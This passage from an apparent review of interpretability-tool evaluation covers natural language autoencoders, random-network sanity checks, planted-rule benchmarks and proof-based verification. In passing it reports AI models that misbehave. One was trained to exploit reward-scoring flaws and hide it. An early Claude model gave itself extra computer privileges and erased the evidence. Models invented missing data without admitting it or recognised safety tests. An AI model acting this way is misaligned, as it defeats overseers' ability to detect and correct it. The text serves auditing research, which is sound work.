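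The descriptions also became more useful during the same training. A judge that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But the descriptions could still get details wrong. One text gave the real name of the singer who performs as Jonn Hart. Its description correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but gave three names, all wrong.

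Zhang and Turner tested how well an NLA can reconstruct activations when its descriptions are false. For the preparatory stage, they asked Claude to write descriptions that were related to each text but false, and then trained the NLA as usual. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally prepared NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible given the text. In the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. Training could still remove useless material. When they added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every preparatory description, that sentence disappeared from the NLA's output within 100 training steps.

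The false NLA scored high partly because Claude had almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even in descriptions that were otherwise made up. The last paragraph of a description is about this word and accounts for most of the score. An NLA whose preparatory descriptions contained only that paragraph explained 67% of the variance.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by changing one at a time and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The true figure is probably higher, since a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the reconstruction score, but masking their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on their general meaning.

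Dingeto also found private codes like the one in the ferry example, using stories and market scenes made from templates so that every fact was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. One code used a detail that the target model had not yet reached in the text. A second reconstructor, trained without that verbalizer's output, depended on the coded claims much less (8–23% of the time, against 53–89% for the original) but still responded to true ones.

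Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and found little evidence of any. These tests can expose a code that depends on word choice or order, but they would probably miss one made of false statements, because they leave the meaning of each statement intact. Denamganaï used an outside reconstructor on two released NLAs and found signs of a private convention in one of them.

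Codes don't explain most of the problem, though. Denamganaï took 96 conversations with one model and 93 with another, and had a language model write a short true account of each, plus alternatives with one or two claims changed. A judge then tried to pick the true account using only the NLA's description. On a scale where 0% is the result with mismatched descriptions and 100% is perfect, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it scored 92–100%. When the alternatives came from different conversations, automated readers scored 58–74% for Qwen. The descriptions were good enough to identify a conversation, but not to establish what had happened in it.

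### Rewarding more than the best single guess

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward. The reconstructor has to produce a single estimate, and the best one depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out the last two, but the average of the first two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four. The reconstructor therefore can't improve its estimate, and this true and useful description gets no more reward than an empty one.

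Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, trains the reconstructor to remove random noise from a copy of the activation, using the description as a guide. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to choose between them, so including the word increases the reward. The full reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise, so it is sensitive to the whole range of activations that fit a description.

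| Target model | Training | Correct answers about the text | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
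| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The improvement barely reduces usefulness, but most claims still lack support. The new reward also doesn't depend on whether the text supports the claims, so a model could still earn it by writing in a private code.

### Whose knowledge the text contains

A describer that is a language model may report facts from its own training instead of information held in the target model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information *privileged* if people can get it from the target model's internal states but not by reading its input or prompting it. They studied two earlier methods, Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, and LIT, which trains the copy to answer questions about activations.

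The first experiment repeated a common test, in which the describer receives the target model's activations on a text about, say, the United States and has to name the country's currency. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT was right 64% of the time on average and Patchscopes 38%. But Llama-3.1-8B also scored 64% when given the text and question instead of the activations. A second experiment recovered much of the original text from the activations, so a describer could identify the topic and answer using facts from its own training. Success on this test therefore doesn't show which facts the target model has learned.

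To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about invented people that the describer had never seen. When the facts matched stereotypes about the people's names, LIT identified the country of origin 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, LIT was right 3% of the time, and its answers fitted the stereotypes better than they fitted the facts the target model had learned. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on all six questions.

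In the more telling reverse experiment, the describer was trained on facts about the invented people and the target model was not, so a faithful description could not contain the answers. Both methods still gave the correct answers between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may be lucky guesses from a short list of attributes, but none could have come from the target model.

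An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of its target model, so the facts stored in their weights rarely differ much. This makes the verbalizer's claims more likely to be correct, but it also makes correct claims harder to interpret. If a description includes a fact stored in both models, the fact may have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. If it came from the verbalizer's weights, the target may not have been using it when it produced the activation.

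### Tests modelled on audits

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces three tests closer to what auditors need. All three use the model Qwen3-8B.

The first concerns hidden knowledge. Qwen was given blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and was asked to estimate the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The older methods had failed to beat plain reading in this comparison. Much of the information wasn't exclusive to the activations, since the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 could infer it from the text, but Qwen's activations apparently contained more than its answers from the text showed.

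In the second test, the researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen chose the wrong answer, they removed the misleading square and asked again. If Qwen now answered correctly, the square had caused the mistake. A judge then read the NLA's description and tried to tell mistakes caused by the square from ordinary errors.

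The third test used 62 office tasks that were impossible because some required information was missing. The researchers kept the cases in which Qwen invented the information without admitting it, and looked for signs of this in the descriptions. Some contained phrases such as "mock license records". Honest transcripts triggered a false alarm only about 1% of the time. However, results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare NLA designs.

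In the evaluations Bazzani and Mossing tracked during training, every score rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for dating books and for identifying how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may drop details that are valuable to an auditor in favor of details that help the reconstructor more.

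They also tried rewarding accurate claims directly, with another language model as the judge. Fifty extra training steps with this reward made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong.

None of their changes improved detection of misleading hints. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on a broader task. Automated agents tried to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and those with activation-reading tools did no better than those that just read the transcript.

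Denamganaï's results suggest a different explanation. In a similar hint task with two other models, a linear probe trained for the purpose could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. In those models, at least, the activation contained the information and the verbalizer left it out. The NLA is far more complex than the probe, but it wasn't trained to answer any particular question.

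### The case for using them anyway

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes rather than literally, giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring words, and treating the result as a hypothesis to check by other means. Even an unreliable source of good ideas can be useful to an auditor, who often starts without a precise question.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model began to write in it, as if the user's "real" language were Russian. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so the finding no longer depends on the NLA.

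In a more controlled test, Anthropic used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. An automated auditor had to discover the model's motive. Anthropic reported that, without access to the data that had created the motive, the auditor succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. When the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained documents about the flaws, searching worked well alone and the NLA added nothing.

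The verbalizer in this test was a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have described its own knowledge of the flaws. But the activations seem to have mattered too. NLAs for a later layer presumably started from the same model, yet their explanations mentioned particular odd behaviours and not the general idea of exploiting the scoring system.

Researchers have since used NLAs in audits of newer models. Bazzani and Mossing mention an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript confirms that the model removed the evidence but is not enough to confirm why.

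### Which claims people can check

The cost of a check depends on what the claim is about.

| Claim in the description | How to check it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text mentions a white jacket | Search the text | Very low |
| The model will end the line with "rabbit" | Let the model continue | Low |
| A hint caused the answer | Remove the hint and run the model again | Low |
| The model has already planned the rhyme | Change the activation and see whether the rhyme changes | Moderate |
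| The model believes that it is being tested | No direct check | – |

For the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description, changed related words too, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these activations to the target model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't include any particular answer. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice in such a case, but note that it might represent an instruction or a tendency rather than a belief.

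Claims about beliefs are the hardest to check and among the most important. If a model behaves well in a safety test only because it has recognised the test, its good behaviour is poor evidence of safety. Anthropic's NLA descriptions contained signs that the model recognised a test in 16% of cases in a destructive coding test, where the model never mentioned it, and in less than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic, or pushed activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing, the descriptions generally changed as expected. This is good evidence that some part of the activation distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes.

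They conclude that independent checks are missing where people most want to use the tool. Trust based on past reliability doesn't help much either, because nobody can count how often claims about a model's beliefs have been right. They propose that reports separate the clauses that identify an activation from those that explain it, mark every untested explanation as a hypothesis, and include the error rate for checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for the rest. This is a sensible precaution, but the error rate for uncheckable claims could be higher or lower than that.

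### Training the target instead

Dingeto's remedy is to change the target model. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction had failed, because it learned to rearrange its sentences without making more of its claims matter. The alternative, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the target model during its own training. Each one reads the activation at a chosen layer and predicts a chosen fact about the text, such as whether a certain word has occurred. The target model now minimises

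language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

where w sets the importance of the second term. The model therefore learns to store these facts in a form that a linear probe can read. To make sure that the predictors and the model haven't developed a private code of their own, Dingeto measures success with new probes trained afterwards.

On the artificial stories, new NLAs for the altered models described the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small real language model. The descriptions' statements that a word had occurred were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. A probe separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. With 64 chosen words, the model's predictions of ordinary text did not get detectably worse.

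Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaced a true word in a description with a false one, picking whichever false word gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the score's penalty for lying. The RECAP probe still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95, while an ordinary probe on the unaltered model fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing.

The NLA now only supplies claims, and a linear probe, the simplest tool in this account, checks them. The method covers only facts that somebody chose in advance. For other words, the RECAP probe did no better than the ordinary one (0.66 against 0.70), so the method doesn't help with the unexpected findings that make NLAs attractive to auditors. Developers also have to keep the extra predictors in place during further training, because without them the facts become harder to read within a few hundred steps. A readable fact may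 also have no influence on the model. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

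## Testing a tool without reading its insides

Dingeto's probes check an NLA's claims one at a time. Researchers can also test a tool as a whole, without understanding how it works. They can run it on a network that has learned nothing or one whose rule they already know. They can also compare its explanation with the target model's behaviour on new inputs, count the bits the explanation saves, or turn the explanation into a proof.

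### Networks that have learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, introduced an early version of the first test. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights, either all together or one layer at a time, and checked whether the map changed. For the simple function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, a tool based on slopes returns the weights, so randomising them changes the explanation. In a second test, they compared maps from a classifier trained on real labels with those from one trained on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same can't be describing what the classifier learned. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the popular methods guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed in this way.

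But the result can depend on the test images. If an image contains only one object, a map that traces edges and a map that shows what the classifier uses may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the right object in trained models and produced visibly different maps for a random model.

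Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, and scored each description by how well it predicted which words activate the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for small models.

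To find out where the structure came from, Heap and colleagues also ran trained models on noise, replacing each word's usual list of numbers with new random numbers every time the word occurred. The scores fell to about chance. In a random network with ordinary inputs, "dog" starts as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers keep it distinct from other words. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "dog", and "the word dog" correctly describes it.

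Some of the structure in random networks is real. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z contains a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer that multiplies x by W produces Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same features in new directions. In small experiments, random networks with ReLU also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may accurately describe this simple computation, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

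Their result instead shows that a good description score isn't enough to tell a learned concept from a word detector. They could tell the two apart by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few words.

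In the experiment that Shi and colleagues cite, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the target model unchanged and randomised part of the tool. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting value. Compared with full training, this barely lowered the description score of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B (from 0.90 to 0.88) and reduced the variance explained from 0.85 to 0.79. These SAEs also did as well as fully trained ones at editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without disturbing others.

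However, features kept "close" to their random start still had plenty of room to learn. The rule allowed a direction such as 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. This direction has a similarity of 0.6 to u, whereas two random directions among Gemma's 2,304 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With the directions completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training. Those two measures therefore distinguish trained SAEs from random ones, but the accuracy of the best single feature at recognising a concept was 0.70 in both cases. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

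*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns such comparisons into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The proposed test runs the tool on the trained network and on B randomised copies, then computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

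If 3 of 20 copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/21, or 0.19, which is weak evidence that the tool has found anything the network learned. If none do, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from BERT's activations. They beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on 100 random copies of the model at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. This control measures how much the trained layers add, so a layer can fail the test and still contain the information. Much of the information is already in the numbers that represent each word, and it survives a pass through random layers.

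Researchers also have to choose what to randomise. In a test with place names, the paper kept a Pythia model's word representations and randomised the layers above them. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. A researcher who had randomised everything would have credited the layers with geographical information that was already in the word representations.

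Hewitt and Liang's control tasks apply the same idea to a probe's labels, and the reversible alignment maps that matched untrained language models fail this kind of control. But a tool can pass it and still give a misleading account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to both A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces every output. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 exposes the circuit with only A in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal such a backup route.

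### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers can test a tool on data whose structure they created, checking whether it finds that structure. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers formed by adding about 20 of 3,200 possible directions. They gave each SAE 3,200 features, enough for one per direction. One popular design, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the directions, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts in text are, TopK found 43% and the other three designs found 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. A decent reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are right.

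In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in language models. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Each case has ten fields, which for a car include colour, price and horsepower. Each model learned its own random decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields.

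A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation that names only irrelevant fields, and the rest received no training in explanation. These differences matter because an auditor can sometimes get the answer by asking the model. If a tool's output prompts an auditor to ask better questions, the tool may seem to have revealed something inside the model that the auditor could have learned by questioning the model without the tool.

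Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the example decisions that the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information that the tool's output provides about the decision beyond everything else the auditor has. It is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the tool provides 0.02 nats, it can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If a truthful explanation has already revealed the whole rule, the tool can add nothing. (The limit applies to ideal predictors. A real auditor could gain more, because a tool can draw attention to a pattern that was already visible in the examples.)

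In the experiment, one language model saw ten of the target model's decisions, plus one tool's output on the same ten cases, and wrote a rule. Another language model applied the rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of the target model's decisions that the rule predicted correctly. Each figure is uncertain by about two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful | False |
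| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how much the decision would change if the numbers for each word changed slightly, and relevance patching is a refined version of the same idea. The logit lens shows which words an intermediate layer would predict. Circuit tracing follows transcoder features through the network. Asking the model worked best when the explanations were truthful. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching helped, and both are among the simplest tools tested.

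The tools that helped did so because their scores depend on which fields the decision depends on. For relevance patching, whether a field was in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the field's score. For the logit lens, it accounted for only 2%, while which field it was accounted for 47%, regardless of the rule. SAE scores were no better than chance at picking out the relevant fields.

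The advantage of looking inside was still small. A program with no access to the model's insides, but built to assume that the rule was a decision tree, took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, so knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as having the gradients. Relevance patching had a clearer lead in finding the right fields (an F1 score of 78, against 62 with no tool), but the auditor then had to work out the exact thresholds from ten examples. For rules with four fields, every method scored between about 57% and 61%.

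Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to work in real audits. That may be too harsh on SAEs and circuit tracing. The experiment used existing SAEs and transcoders, which were trained before the rules were planted and may have had no features for them. The researchers also had to cut the circuit traces down to a size the auditor could read. More generally, planting a rule tests whether a tool can find that kind of rule in a model trained that way, and the behaviours that auditors worry about may arise differently.

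A tool can also produce the right evidence without leading investigators to the right conclusion. Zhong and colleagues describe another 2026 benchmark, AuditBench, which reports this problem when automated investigators examine models with hidden behaviours. AuditBench doesn't limit how many questions investigators can ask the model, so it is less suited to measuring what the tools add.

### New inputs

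Researchers fit many tools to one set of inputs and then score them on similar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) looked at what happens on different inputs. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers simplified the vectors that control this attention by keeping only the few directions along which the vectors varied most in the training data.

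With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new arrangements. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that matter only in harder cases.

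A simplification can also err by outperforming the original model. When Friedman and colleagues made the model attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention, the result matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. This simplification was not fitted to any data, so more varied data wouldn't have prevented the mismatch.

Similar gaps appeared in models that had learned to predict Java code and then received code in other programming languages. The largest was for an attention head that helps to repeat names from earlier in the code. Simplifying this head reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting produced no gap, so a tool can remain accurate after one change of data but not after another.

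These simplifications were fairly rigid. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that testing on new inputs matters more as tools for locating variables become more powerful, since such tools can overfit their training inputs. One example is the reversible alignment map that failed when the names changed. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tries to prevent this problem by adding provable stability guarantees to existing circuit-finding methods. On unfamiliar data, its circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones, with up to 41% fewer neurons.

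A tool can go wrong even on familiar kinds of input, in the cases where the target model makes mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits for a task in which GPT-2 chooses between two names. In one standard test, the circuits gave the model's answer 97.3–99.5% of the time when the model was right, but only 11.4–41.7% of the time when it was wrong. Since there were only two names, the circuits chose the correct one in most of the cases where the model chose the wrong one, so they can't explain those mistakes.

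Mistakes tend to be close calls, which a small change can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with equally close correct answers, the gap shrank in several multiple-choice tests but remained in the names task. They then searched for attention heads missing from the best-known circuit for this task. Adding these heads raised the share of reproduced mistakes on 26,000 new sentences from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Because the heads had little effect on correct answers, a test based on correct answers had not revealed that they were missing.

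Predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs is different from finding the mechanism behind it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit every training example. One is that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other is that the brackets are properly nested. The rules give different answers for "))((", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested.

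The researchers looked for attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, so the heads were good predictors. But when the researchers removed the heads, they found that some had worked against the rule. Those heads were a sign that the model had learned about nesting, but they weren't the part that applied the rule. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know how a model will behave, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to change the behaviour by editing those heads.

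Some one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings and relied only on the first bracket. They didn't do this on familiar strings, so testing on those would not have revealed it. Someone has to think of the right new inputs to find such behaviour, and a good result on those inputs still leaves others untested.

### Charging for complexity

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) uses description length to penalise complicated SAEs, as Voita and Titov did for probes. Alice now wants to send Bob a large set of activations, and an SAE is useful to the extent that it shortens the message.

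Suppose each activation has 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small, and Alice sends each number with 8 bits of precision. Without an SAE, an activation takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits. With an SAE that has 16,384 features, 64 of them active, she sends:

1. The names of the active features. Since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, each name takes 14 bits, or 896 in total.
2. Their strengths, at 8 bits each, or 512 in total.
3. A correction for the reconstruction error. If this takes 2 bits for each of the 768 numbers, it comes to 1,536.

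The total is 2,944 bits, less than half the 6,144 needed without the SAE. But Bob can't use the message without the decoder, which contains 768 × 16,384 numbers, or about 101 million bits. Alice saves 3,200 bits on each activation, so she must send about 31,500 activations before the savings make up for sending the decoder.

Including the decoder exposes a tool that merely memorises. A lookup table with a separate feature for each of a million activations needs only 20 bits to name the right one, and it makes no errors. Its decoder, however, has to contain all million activations:

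| Method | Bits per activation | Bits for the decoder | Total for a million activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No SAE | 6,144 | 0 | 6.14 billion |
| SAE | 2,944 | 0.10 billion | 3.04 billion |
| Lookup table | 20 | 6.14 billion | 6.16 billion |

The same accounting penalizes needless features. Doubling their number adds one bit to each of the 64 feature names and another 101 million bits to the decoder. Over a million activations, this comes to about 165 extra bits per activation, so doubling is justified only if it saves at least that many bits by reducing the reconstruction error. PolySAE's interaction terms add only about six bits per activation, but PolySAE usually failed to reduce the error, so by this standard the terms were often not worth adding.

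The method leaves out the encoder, which matters when a tool is complicated. Bob needs the decoder but not the encoder, since Alice has already used the encoder to choose the features. An encoder with 100 million parameters adds no bits to the total, however hard it is to understand. An NLA's verbalizer would also be left out, but its reconstructor would count in full. Researchers who want to penalise an unreadable encoder have to add its parameters themselves. At 8 bits each, 100 million parameters would bring the SAE's total to 3.84 billion bits, still well below the total without an SAE.

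A short description also doesn't show that the target model uses the features. Activations from an untrained network contain structure from the text, so an SAE could compress those too. Description length can rule out a lookup table, but finding out how much of the compression depends on what the model learned requires running the same test on an untrained network.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

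The strictest test uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the target model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the test's central component, a program called the verifier, which takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns an accuracy that the model is certain to reach. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, applied this test to small transformers that output the largest number in a list.

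One can always prove a model's accuracy by running it on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million lists of four and more than a billion billion lists of ten. A correct explanation provides a shortcut. Suppose the explanation is that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Ignoring the order of the list, the verifier can then check each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers to confirm that the larger one gets more attention by a sufficient margin. The model copies the number that gets more attention than every other number in its list, so these checks cover all the lists.

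If the explanation is wrong, the checks fail and the verifier returns a weak guarantee, such as an accuracy of at least 10%, but never a false one. The explanation can therefore come from a person, an SAE or a language model that nobody understands. People have to trust only the verifier, which can be a short program. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the model led to shorter proofs, and used the strength of the guarantee to grade how faithful an explanation was.

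No explanation accounts for everything in a network, and a proof has to assume that whatever is left over does as much harm as possible. Small leftovers may mostly cancel out in practice, as the effects of random masks did in parameter decomposition, but they could all push the output the same way. If their combined effect could exceed the correct answer's lead over the other answers, the proof fails, even for a model that is almost always right. Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless errors and say that the way they build up is a key obstacle.

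Their models had one attention layer and no MLP blocks, which made them far simpler than any practical language model. Even for these models, the researchers couldn't find a much shorter proof for the part of the network that copies the number. The method also needs a precise statement to prove, such as "the output is the largest number in the list", and nobody has written a comparably precise definition of honesty. Gross and colleagues suggest that larger models may require estimates of what the leftovers typically do, rather than the worst they could do. The verifier would then no longer rule out an unusual input that makes the estimate wrong.
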